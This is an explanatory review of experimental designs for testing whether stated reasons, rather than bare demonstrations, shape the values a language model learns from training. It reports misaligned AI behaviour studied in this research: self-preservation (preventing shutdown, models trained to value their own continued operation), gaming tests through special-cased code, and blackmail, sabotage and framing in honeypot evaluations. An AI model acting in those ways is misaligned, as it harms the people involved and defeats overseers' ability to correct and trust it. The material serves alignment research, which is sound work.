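# Experimental designs for comparing principle-based and example-based value training

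## What does a comparison of principles and examples try to find out?

Value training is training meant to give a language model lasting dispositions, such as honesty or a willingness to accept human oversight. Example-based training uses demonstrations of the desired behaviour, without reasons for it. Principle-based training uses text that states values or the reasons for a behaviour, with or without examples.

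The choice between principles and examples matters because developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation. Users make requests that nobody foresaw, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this among the reasons why the company's models do not yet behave entirely as it intends. A comparison of principles and examples therefore tests how a model acts in situations that its training left out, and whether the reasons in the training text made any difference there. The effect of the reasons is hard to establish because text that explains a behaviour is usually longer than text that shows it, and often recommends something slightly different.

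### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model trains on text from the web, books and code, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of an openly published model family, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining. The newer *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports 7.1 trillion. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and can write dialogue for an honest bookkeeper or a dishonest one.

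Midtraining continues pretraining's next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective set of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material with general text. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE each used about 100 billion tokens for midtraining, under 2 per cent of the pretraining total, to improve mathematics and other skills. Safety researchers have also used this phase to train values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model on documents that resemble pretraining text and contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence its later behaviour. The documents are not written as conversations. The paper's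 training runs used between 1 million and 1 billion tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to answer requests. The developer supplies requests and responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses in full. If a response contains a refusal and two sentences of reasons, the model learns to produce both.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a score determines which kinds of response become more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes several sources for the score: a reward model that imitates human preferences, a stronger AI model that ranks the answers, or, in mathematics and coding, a program that checks them. Many developers do preference tuning before reinforcement learning, and in that step the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning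 gives the model no finished text to copy, so it can teach a reason only if the scoring favours responses that contain it. This is one argument for studying explanations at the earlier stages, and convenience is another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

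The later stages of training often draw on a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. OpenAI's spec contains hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, and short examples of compliant and non-compliant answers. OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers, while Anthropic calls its spec a constitution and writes it primarily for the model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a January 2026 post, describes a move from a list of standalone principles to a text that gives the reasons behind them. A spec affects a model's weights only through training material made from it. Claude models generate several kinds from the constitution: documents about it, conversations to which it is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of responses.

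### One refusal in three forms

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an assistant to change the date on a refrigeration check so that a late check looks on time to the auditor. A developer who wants the assistant to decline could write any of the following training texts.

| Form | Training text |
|---|---|
| Bare example | The manager's request, with the response: "I won't change the date on this check. I can add a note that records when it took place." |
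| Example with its reason | The same request, with the response: "I won't change the date on this check. I can add a note that records when it took place. The auditor relies on this log to learn what happened, and a false date would mislead her about whether the food was safe." |
| Document | An article for warehouse staff: "AI clerks decline to backdate inspection logs. A log is useful because people who were absent can trust it. Once a clerk alters one entry for convenience, readers cannot tell which of the others to believe." |

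Both responses have the same target behaviour, declining and offering an honest note, and differ only in the explanation. The document contains no request or response, though it mentions in passing what AI clerks do. Descriptive documents often include examples of behaviour in this way. Baines and colleagues found that their generated documents about a set of rules included many explicit demonstrations of models following the rules, and they had to filter some of these out to test the effect of description alone.

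The invented case has a real counterpart. In an appendix, Kutasov and colleagues print extracts from two training responses in which an AI agent turns down a chance to cheat. In one, the agent reasons that changing performance data would amount to falsifying records and that it must operate transparently. In the other, which comes from a different scenario, the agent gives much less attention to its ethical obligations. Training on the more reflective kind of response reduced harmful behaviour further than training on responses that merely avoided it. Much of what follows discusses why.

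### What "principle-based" can mean

Researchers use the idea of teaching principles for three different practices, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

One practice, shown in the middle row of the table, puts reasons inside the responses used for supervised fine-tuning. Studies differ in where the reasons appear. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's private reasoning and use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees. In one condition of *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the reasons appear in a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer.

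Another practice is to train the model on documents before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues generate varied documents that discuss a model spec, train a base model on them, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues add fictional stories, whose narration can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. The document format itself also has an effect. When Kutasov and colleagues recast their documents as conversations, in which a user asked a question and a lightly rephrased document was the answer, the resulting models recalled the constitution less accurately than models trained on the documents themselves, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. An experiment that compares documents with reasons to conversations without them therefore changes both the format and the presence of reasons.

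The remaining practice varies the spec. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one added the values and motivations behind each rule, and one broke each rule into many subrules. The explanation then reaches the model indirectly, through the documents and responses that the generating model produces from the spec. Li and colleagues remark that developers have so far chosen between explanations and explicit rules largely by philosophical argument. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulator to talk a model out of. They still expect good judgement, together with a few well-understood rules, to generalise better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints". Li and colleagues also state the opposing hypothesis, that detailed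 rules cover more cases and that values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar ones.

### Why examples leave the value open

The case for explanations rests on the fact that one example can fit several different dispositions. An honest assistant would decline to backdate the refrigeration log, but so would one that cared only about obeying the law or sparing its employer a fine, or one that simply disliked editing files. These assistants would behave differently in other situations. The one that disliked editing would refuse to correct a date that a colleague really did mistype, even though the correction would be honest. The one that cared only about the law would have no reason to refuse to write a flattering but false reference that no law prohibits, whereas an honest assistant would object.

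In symbols, write a_v(x) for the action that value v recommends in situation x. A training set that pairs situations x₁, …, xₙ with actions a₁, …, aₙ fits every value v for which

a_v(xᵢ) = aᵢ for all i from 1 to n.

The examples underdetermine the value if two values, v and w, both fit them but lead to different actions in some situation x that training left out, so that a_v(x) ≠ a_w(x). More examples do not necessarily help. A thousand further refusals to backdate logs would rule out none of the dispositions above, but one example of correcting a typing error would rule out the dislike of editing.

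Baines and colleagues deliberately built examples that fit two motives. In their invented shipping world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk might look for the lowest price, or it might follow a charter that ranks the qualified crews by criteria such as how few runs each has received that year. The charter never mentions price, so the experimenters could set prices as they liked, and they produced 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives lead to the same choice of crew. Li and colleagues made the same point with statements of preference about cheese, which fit a concern for affordability, a fondness for American things, or no wider value at all.

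Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training gives too little coverage, a model falls back on expectations it formed in pretraining, including expectations about AIs drawn from fiction. Askell and Carlsmith worry instead about traits a model might infer from the rules it is trained on. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that it is the sort of entity that protects itself first, and carry that trait into conversations about anything else.

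An explanation could close the gap by naming the value the examples share, but a developer could get the same benefit by choosing examples on which the rival values disagree. A model may also learn to repeat a reason without acting on it. Baines and colleagues compared two models that discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation at roughly equal rates. One followed the charter when assigning crews. The other, after a small amount of contrary fine-tuning, mostly chose the cheapest crew. Testing whether explanations help therefore requires measuring what models do.

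### The quantity to estimate

Take a single starting model and train two copies of it. Both copies receive the same behavioural targets and the same budget of tokens and compute. The training text of one copy contains the explanation, and the training text of the other does not. The effect of the explanation is the difference in how the two copies behave on held-out scenarios, that is, test situations which the experimenter keeps out of training and which differ from it in a stated way:

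Δ = Y(B, C, E) − Y(B, C, 0)

Here B stands for the behavioural targets, C for the budget, E for the explanation and 0 for its absence. Y is the share of held-out scenarios in which the model acts as the value requires, averaged over several training runs with different random starting points (seeds). If the copy trained with the explanation acts as the value requires in 82 out of 100 scenarios and the copy trained without it does so in 70, Δ is 12 percentage points.

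The definition covers all three practices. When the reasons are inside responses, both copies train on the same actions, but only one sees the accompanying reasons. When the reasons are in documents, the copies share their fine-tuning examples but differ in what they trained on beforehand. When the reasons are in specs, both copies get the same rules, but only one gets the reasons for them. In each case, the copy without reasons needs other material to fill an equal training budget, and the choice of material affects what Δ measures. Baines and colleagues trained their control model on unrelated text with the same number of tokens as the charter documents. This equalises the amount of training but does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the charter documents also contained the rules.

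Δ helps a developer decide what to write next. If a gain came from better answers, the developer should work on the answers. If it came from volume alone, more bare examples might do as well and cost less to write. A developer who only wants the better of two finished models doesn't need Δ and can compare them directly.

Experimenters call a difference between the versions, or arms, of an experiment a confound when it could produce the result in place of the thing under study. Four of them threaten this comparison:

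1. The text with reasons may teach different behaviour, since a writer who has to justify an answer often ends up giving a better one.
2. Explanations add length, so the model that trains on them may improve simply because it received more text or more computation.
3. The explanations may describe situations, or use phrases, that turn up again in the test, which then rewards familiarity.
4. The added text may change the model's general ability to understand a scenario or carry out a plan, and its rate of harmful actions can then rise or fall while its values stay as they were.

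## How can two training sets show the same behaviour and differ only in the reasons?

In a prominent experiment on explained and unexplained good behaviour, the two training sets may have taught different actions as well as different reasons.

### Training on refusals to take the bait

A honeypot evaluation tests whether a model will do harm to reach its goal in a fictional scenario. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time, averaged across the three tests. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing them, so its pretraining data could not have described them.

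Claude generated tens of thousands of training scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical means of achieving it, such as sabotaging a rival AI or preventing its own shutdown. The team sampled responses and used an LLM judge, a language model with grading instructions, to discard those in which the assistant used the unethical means. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Every transcript showed an assistant declining an unethical option much like those in the tests, yet supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

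The team then sampled new responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues call this paragraph a system prompt injection. The most effective one described an agent that thinks carefully about the role of AI, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust and leaves final decisions to humans. The team again kept only transcripts in which the assistant had not taken the bait. It deleted the injection before training, so the model learned to give these responses to the ordinary prompt. The new responses were more likely to reason about the model's ethics and values, whereas those sampled without the injection might just ignore the harmful option. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

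Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of these measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the gap. Increasing the training set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate further, to about 1 per cent. They conclude that good actions help, but that examples with admirable reasoning for those actions work better. Their heading for the experiment, "the reasons matter more than the actions", is a stronger claim.

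### What changed along with the reasons

In a shorter summary on Anthropic's website, Kutasov and colleagues write that they reached 3 per cent by rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values and ethics. In the technical post, however, they describe sampling new responses with the injected paragraph. They did rewrite responses for a different dataset, in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas. The difference matters for a claim about reasons because rewriting can leave the action in a response unchanged, whereas sampling again under new instructions can also change the action.

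The judge's filter does little to prevent this. For a scenario x, let a₀(x) be the action in the plain response and a₁(x) the action in the response with more reasoning. Let h(a) equal 1 if an action takes the bait and 0 if it does not. The filter ensures that

h(a₀(x)) = h(a₁(x)) = 0,

but matched behaviour requires a₀(x) = a₁(x), which is a much stronger condition. An agent can leave the bait alone by getting on with its work, reporting the temptation, protesting to management or asking a human to decide. The injected paragraph favoured some of these over others, since arguing against unjust rules and deferring to humans are both things an agent does.

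The two sample responses mentioned earlier differ in more than their reasons. The first agent, which responded under the injected paragraph, refuses to falsify performance data and criticises the metric. It plans to finish its urgent tasks, document the situation, object to the decision criteria and seek proper channels. The second agent, which had no injection, assesses boat repairs and has a chance to sabotage a competitor. It dwells on the safety of the vessels and then declines, because sabotage "would compromise my integrity and potentially create unpredictable risks". Both responses therefore give reasons, but only the first includes a protest. Since the scenarios also differ, we cannot tell whether the two agents would have acted alike in the same situation. The first agent also calls itself "explicitly opposed to deception", which is almost the wording of the deleted paragraph, so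 training on its response teaches a self-description as well as an argument.

Filtering each set separately may also leave the two sets with different scenarios. Suppose Claude shows the unwanted behaviour in 40 of 100 hard scenarios when it responds plainly, and in 5 of the same 100 when it responds with the injected paragraph. Filtering then leaves 60 hard scenarios in the plain set and 95 in the reflective set. Cutting both sets to 8,000 transcripts equalises their size but does not restore the missing scenarios. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping a scenario only when both responses to it pass.

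The choice of filter also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting responses with the preference model from Claude's training, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. This did even worse than the LLM judge. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations. Neither filter added reasons to the responses, so selecting among ordinary responses was enough to change the result. The 3 per cent figure comes from the best of several injected paragraphs. Others dealt only with honesty, deference or uncertainty. Because the best paragraph was chosen using the same tests that produced the figure, the figure looks somewhat better than it should, although a gap of 12 percentage points is probably too large to be explained by this.

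Another injected prompt describes an agent that will "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals, and by itself it makes misaligned behaviour more common. Kutasov and colleagues report that placing it before highly aligned responses during training reduced misalignment further. A response can contain the same reasons with or without this prompt, but the prompt changes what the model learns to resist.

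Training can make a model worse even when every action in the training set is correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect one, and the model wrote such code 28 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them without the prompt. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt during training, cheating fell.

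About half of the reasoning traces in those honest examples mentioned the tests, and a third stated an intention to pass them. This suggests that a model learns from the reasoning around an action as well as from the action itself, which supports Kutasov and colleagues' interpretation. But Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the code alone, a comparison that a reader of their post proposed and the lead author agreed would be valuable. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the written reasoning and how much from subtler features of the code.

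*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the contrast between prompts as a training method. Sampling responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them under one that permits it, reduced cheating on tests and sycophancy. The blog version adds that the opposite contrast strongly induces misbehaviour. In the honeypot experiment, only the reflective arm had such a contrast, and it was large. The 12-point gap therefore combines the effects of the reasons and the prompt contrast, along with any differences in action, tone and care. The gap is good evidence that developers should not settle for a model's default responses after filtering out the bad ones, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasons alone.

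### Freezing the action and adding a reason

A stricter design starts with a single response and changes only its reasons. Suppose an AI agent keeps the refrigeration log at a warehouse. According to its system prompt, its goal is 95 per cent on-time checks, and management will replace it with a rival system if it falls short. A check due at 14:00 took place at 14:20. The agent can edit the log, and a supervisor has remarked by email that nobody compares it with the door sensors. In its plain response, the agent enters 14:20 and attaches a note that the check was late. Under an injected paragraph about honesty, it also writes to the auditor and explains itself at length. A filter for falsified times passes both responses, even though the agent contacts the auditor only in the second.

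To add a reason without touching the action, an experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. Take the plain response and mark everything that commits the agent to something. Here that means the time entry and the note, together with any promise made in the text.
2. Give a writer, human or model, the scenario and the marked action. Ask why the action is right, and forbid new facts, steps or promises.
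3. Insert the reason with a program that copies the action, so that no model has a chance to reword it.
4. Compare the two versions character by character outside the reason, and check that the reason fits the action.

The explained version might now begin with "People who were not here rely on this log to know when the check took place." The time entry and the note then follow unchanged. Adding "so the auditor should hear about it today" would introduce a new commitment, and the pair would no longer match.

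Researchers outside value training already use a similar method. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 230,965 recorded actions from online shoppers and had Claude write a reason for each, based on the page and the action. Fine-tuning with these reasons raised one small model's accuracy at predicting the next action from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent, but a larger model's only from 16.7 to 17.3. The models trained with reasons also wrote a reason before each prediction in the test, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on reasons from that of writing them at test time.

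The check in step 4 also has a precedent in *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded people using computers and generated reasoning for their clicks and keystrokes. A separate model compared screenshots from before and after each step and checked whether the reasoning, the described action and the underlying code agreed. It excluded wrong or redundant steps from training. A value experiment needs a similar check because a fluent reason can easily describe an action the agent did not take.

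De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) give the cleanest example of a frozen action in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model on 150 maths problems whose worked solutions put the final answer in a box. In a second arm, they began every solution with the same sentence, in which the model states that it always boxes its final answer. On questions outside maths, models trained on the solutions alone boxed about 10 per cent of their answers, and those trained with the added sentence boxed 94.5 per cent. Because the sentence gives a policy without justifying it, de la Fuente and Conmy call it a minimal stand-in for reasoning. Adding a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set also raised the figure, to 62.5 per cent, and they have no explanation for this. Freezing the action rules it out as the cause of a difference, but does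 not show that the meaning of the added text was the cause.

The position of the reason matters too. Write x for the scenario, a for the text of the action and r for the reason. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole response, which splits in one of two ways:

reason first: log p(r, a | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r)

action first: log p(a, r | x) = log p(a | x) + log p(r | x, a)

The arm without reasons trains on log p(a | x) alone. If the action comes first, the explained arm has the same term plus one for the reason. If the reason comes first, the model learns how to act once it has written a reason, and in the test it may need to write one before it acts well. What the model writes first can strongly affect how it acts. In the boxing experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy removed the training signal from the boxed answer itself, but the model still boxed 97.4 per cent of its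 answers outside maths, because it had learned to state the policy and then acted consistently with what it had written. An experimenter who wants to know whether reasons change behaviour even when the model doesn't state them before acting should include an arm in which the action comes first.

One objection to freezing is that the reasons are rationalisations. Lu and colleagues say that their generated reasons are not meant to reproduce what shoppers thought. This matters less in value training, where the aim is to give the model a good reason, not to recover someone's motive. A more serious problem is that there may be no good reason for the plain action. If the agent had entered the right time but hidden the lateness in a remark nobody would read, the writer would have had to defend a slightly evasive act.

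### Deleting the reasons from a better response

The experimenter can avoid this problem by starting with the reflective response and removing its reasons, so that both arms get the more careful action. At the warehouse, the reflective agent might write, "A false time would mislead the auditor about the food, so I am entering 14:20, attaching a note and telling her that the check was late." Deleting the whole sentence would also delete three actions, so an editor has to reduce it to "I am entering 14:20, attaching a note and telling the auditor that the check was late." The arm without reasons now includes the message to the auditor, which the plain response lacked.

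Removing the reasons from the honeypot transcripts would provide a comparison the published experiment lacks. If a model trained on the stripped transcripts took the bait about 3 per cent of the time, the better actions would account for most of the gain. A rate near 15 per cent would suggest that the gain depends on the reasons, or on something else the editor removed with them.

Language models are imperfect editors, so a model told to add or remove reasons may also change other parts of a response. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model rewrote a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, the rewrites also changed tone, length or grammar. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever the instruction. The paper's remedy is to rewrite twice. Let S be the operation that strips reasons and A the one that adds them. For an explained response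 y, the experimenter would compare S(y) with A(S(y)) and leave out the original y. Both versions have then been through the editor, so if the editor always corrects spelling, both have correct spelling.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions: the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effects add to the effect of interest. Their proof concerns the scores that a reward model gives to finished responses. Either assumption may fail for a training set. An editor may add cautious phrasing when it adds ethical reasons but not when it removes them, and the effects of a text's features can interact during fine-tuning instead of adding. The double rewrite is still a precaution that takes little extra work, provided that the second pass does not change the action.

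The same model should edit both training sets. De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 and the small model they planned to train each rewrite the same responses about animal welfare and self-preservation. Training on GPT-4.1's versions produced stronger traits but lower accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. If one model had written the responses with reasons and the other had written those without, the difference between the models could have been mistaken for an effect of the reasons.

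Some models write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer, so an experiment that deletes this reasoning must also decide what to leave in its place. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) compares ways of training such models on data without reasoning. If the training text contains an empty block and the model is scored on reproducing it, the model is trained to leave the block empty. Masking the block, which means excluding it from the training signal, avoids this. Without masking, the model trained without the reasoning would also learn not to reason, which would confound its comparison with the model that learned from reasons.

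In practice, editors often replace reasons instead of removing them. De la Fuente and Conmy built 2,500 matched responses about animals this way. In one pair, a user asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider. Both responses recommend moving it outdoors. One calls this kinder, since a spider may have experiences that matter morally, and the other calls it simple and practical, since it avoids mess. The second response still gives a reason, so the comparison tests one kind of reason against another rather than a reason against none, as De la Fuente and Conmy make clear.

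### Having blind judges compare the actions

Frozen text is identical by construction, but someone has to check that edited text still shows the same behaviour. Judges should receive the scenario and the two actions in random order, with the reasons removed and no sign of which arm each action came from. Judges who saw the reasons would recognise the reflective arm and might credit it with better conduct.

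They should be asked whether both agents chose the same option, informed the same people, disclosed the same facts and took the same steps that are hard to undo, because "Are these equally good?" is too loose a question. The two original warehouse responses would fail this check because only one agent wrote to the auditor, but they should pass after the deletion described above. The experimenter then drops every failed pair from both arms. If one arm had an extra message in one scenario and lacked one in another, the averages might be equal, but the arms would still teach different behaviour.

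Judges can also try to guess from the action alone which arm it came from. With 1,000 pairs and no remaining difference, they should guess correctly about 500 times. If they guessed correctly 600 times, the actions would still differ between the arms, even if nobody could say how. This test catches differences in thoroughness or politeness that a checklist misses.

A blinded judge can still be inaccurate. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an earlier grader based on GPT-4.1 had over-reported murder in a simulated scenario by about a factor of two, and that the size of the error depended on the arm, so they replaced it. When a language model is the judge, people should therefore check a sample from each arm separately, including pairs known to match and pairs known to differ.

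### Letting a program choose the action

Judges aren't needed if a rule determines the correct action. For the warehouse, a program could draw a due time and an actual time and apply a short rule. The rule would be to enter the actual time and, if it is later than the due time, attach a note stating the delay and notify the auditor. If the due time is 14:00 and the actual time is 14:20, the program produces the entry, a note stating a twenty-minute delay and the message to the auditor. Both arms receive this output, and one arm also receives a reason. Baines and colleagues' shipping clerk, described earlier, works the same way because the charter's ranking determines which crew to choose.

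A program also lets the experimenter control which cases appear. It can include checks that were done on time, and entries where someone really did mistype the date and an honest agent should correct it. Neither arm can then end up with more of these informative cases by accident, as could happen if a model invented the scenarios.

Programmed scenarios cover only a narrow set of behaviours. No rule can compute the right advice for someone torn between loyalty to a friend and honesty with an employer, and much of what developers want from value training is judgement of that kind. The scenarios also tend to look alike, so a model may learn to recognise the template. A language model can vary the surrounding story while the program fixes the times and the action, but researchers must then check that the story still contains the right times. The method is best suited to testing whether reasons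 can have any effect. Deletion with blind judging uses responses closer to those that developers would actually train on.

### When giving a reason is part of the behaviour

All of these methods assume that a response divides into an action and a reason. This division is easy to make when the action is a log entry, but harder when the agent is talking to a person. If the supervisor asks the agent to enter 13:55 and it explains why it refuses, she can dispute the explanation, point out that the sensor clock is wrong, or change the rota so that the next check is on time. A refusal without an explanation doesn't help her do any of these. So if the developer cares how the model treats people, two responses with the same log entry may still differ in behaviour.

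Self-preservation is a clearer case. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to value their own continued operation, and one training question asked whether the assistant wanted to keep answering questions. In the explained response, the assistant says it does and gives its reasons. In the edited response, it says that maintaining the ability to answer questions is useful. The user asked about a preference, so removing the first-person stake changed the answer. De la Fuente and Conmy therefore treat their self-preservation result as a comparison between different forms and strengths of argument.

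The same difficulty can affect the measurement. In the animal-welfare test, a judge scored each response from 0 to 5 for how much concern it expressed. Models trained on welfare reasons scored higher than models trained on practical ones. But a model could score higher by repeating the reasons it had learned, even if it recommended the same treatment of spiders as the other models. The result shows that the reasons carried over to new prompts, but not that the models' advice would lead to better treatment of animals.

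An experimenter has to decide beforehand whether explaining is part of the target behaviour. If it is not, the score should depend only on the agent's actions, such as which time it entered and whether it sent the message. The test can also use scenarios in which the agent works alone, so that fluent self-justification cannot raise the score. Alternatively, the experimenter can put the reasons in private working or a separate training document, so that the user sees the same words in both arms. Kutasov and colleagues could not separate reasons from behaviour in this way, because every reason in their transcripts was part of the visible response.

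If explaining is part of the target behaviour, a response without a reason is a worse response and cannot serve as the control. The responses in both arms must then give the supervisor a reason for refusing to enter 13:55. The reason could be the auditor's need for a true record in one arm and the fine for falsifying logs in the other, with the same entry and note in both.

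## Can the same examples teach different values when only the reasons change?

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same warehouse responses but gives each copy a different reason for them. The first copy's reason is that the auditor needs a true record, and the second's is that falsifying logs carries a fine. If the copies later act differently when honesty and the law require different things, the difference must come from the reasons or the text that presented them, because the examples were identical.

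### What a swap of reasons controls for

A reason-swap experiment needs examples that fit two values, v and w, and two bodies of text of similar length and form. E_v gives v as the reason for the examples, and E_w gives w. It also needs test scenarios where v and w lead to different behavior. For example, a customer might phone the warehouse to ask when his pallet of fish left the cold store. The true answer would lose the sale, and no law covers the call. A model that values accuracy should give the true time, while one that aims only to avoid fines has no reason to.

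In the notation used for Δ, the result is

S = Y_v(B, C, E_v) − Y_v(B, C, E_w),

where Y_v is the share of test scenarios in which the model acts on v. Both terms have the same behavioural targets B because both arms train on the same file of examples. They have the same budget C without any filler, because each arm gets a full-length explanation. If long explanations make a model better at following a scenario, or more timid, this should happen in both arms and largely cancel out. Measuring v and w on separate tests adds another safeguard. Each arm should beat the other on the test of its own value, and a general change in ability would not produce that crossing pattern.

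The swap alone does not measure how much a reason helps compared with no reason, so an experimenter also needs an arm trained on neutral text. Suppose a model acts on v in 80 per cent of scenarios after training with E_v, 40 per cent after training with E_w, and 78 per cent after training on neutral text. S is then 40 points, but only 2 of them come from the right explanation raising the rate, and the other 38 come from the wrong one lowering it. The swap also does not rule out an effect of familiar wording, since E_v may share vocabulary with the test of v.

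An experimenter can swap the reasons inside the responses, as de la Fuente and Conmy did in their paired answers about animals, but then a model can score well by repeating the reasons it was trained to write. Putting the reasons in separate documents avoids this, because the fine-tuning responses can then contain no reasons and be identical across conditions.

### One set of cheese preferences, two explanations

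Li and colleagues used documents in this way in their cheese experiment. They wrote two specs that gave an assistant called Llama the same tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed the tastes to a concern for affordable, accessible things, and the other to support for America. They generated documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on each set. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same conversations about cheese. In many of these conversations, the user asked for a preference and told the assistant not to explain it.

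Li and colleagues tested the models on topics unrelated to cheese. In areas such as art, transport and fashion, the model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items. On economic and cultural questions, the model trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds. They also trained models on the documents and general instructions without the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended value less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the conversations.

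This is good evidence that preferences alone don't determine which value a model learns, and that earlier text can determine it. It is weaker evidence about reasons, because the documents contained more than reasons. The pro-America set that Li and colleagues released has 6,400 documents. Of these, 1,600 are about what makes a cheese American, 1,200 about American cheeses that Llama likes, 800 about foreign cheeses that it dislikes, and 1,400 about how it talks about its preferences. The other 1,400 are labeled "Core Nationalistic Philosophy", and one of them treats national loyalty as a virtue. After midtraining, the instruction tuning teaches the model that it is Llama.

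A model could therefore give patriotic political answers simply because it has learned that Llama is patriotic and that it is Llama, without drawing on the cheese examples. Alternatively, the explanation for the cheese preference could matter. The model learns that Llama likes cheddar *because* it supports American producers, and further training on examples of liking cheddar then strengthens that underlying value. The swap changed both the stated value and the "because", so a difference between the two models is compatible with either process.

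A further arm could test whether connecting Llama's tastes in cheese to its patriotism has any effect beyond stating both. Its documents would describe the tastes and the patriotism in separate places, without connecting them. If the model trained in this arm gave the same political answers as the one in the original arm, the connection would have added nothing, and a developer could simply state the value.

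### Whether documents and examples work together

There is also a way to look for the longer route without writing new documents. If the documents work by telling the model what the cheese examples mean, their effect should grow when the model trains on those examples. If they work by stating a value, the effect should be about the same with or without the cheese. Baines and colleagues call the second possibility generic spillover and set out a test for the first. For a trait score T, they calculate

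I = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

This is an interaction effect. The formula is easier to read with its terms in a different order:

I = [T(both) − T(fine-tuning only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)].

The first bracket is what the documents add for a model that trains on the cheese examples, and the second is what they add for a model that does not. Li and colleagues found that documents plus cheese beat documents alone, but that comparison uses only two of the four terms. The cheese conversations might have raised the score by the same amount without the documents, in which case the effects of the two kinds of training would simply add up.

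Baines and colleagues measured all four terms on six models. They made three versions of each model: one with affordability documents, one with pro-America documents and one with neither. They fine-tuned each version with and without the cheese conversations. They reconstructed part of the procedure because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. The table shows the interaction for each value, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

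| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

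Llama's America figure means that the documents raised its pro-America score by 0.16 more when it also trained on cheese than when it did not. Of the twelve effects, six are clearly positive, one (Gemma on America) is marginal, and five are not significantly different from zero. Baines and colleagues conclude that effects of this kind are small and inconsistent at this scale. The inconsistency is more troubling than the small size. Nemo has the largest effect for affordability and none for America, Llama has the reverse pattern, and only Granite is clearly positive on both.

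An interaction can be positive even when the combination does not give the strongest value. OLMo was more pro-American with the pro-America documents alone than with the documents and the cheese conversations together, yet its interaction is 0.092. This is possible only if the cheese conversations on their own lowered OLMo's pro-America score by more than 0.092. The documents made that drop smaller, so they did affect what the examples taught, but this is quite different from an example activating a value.

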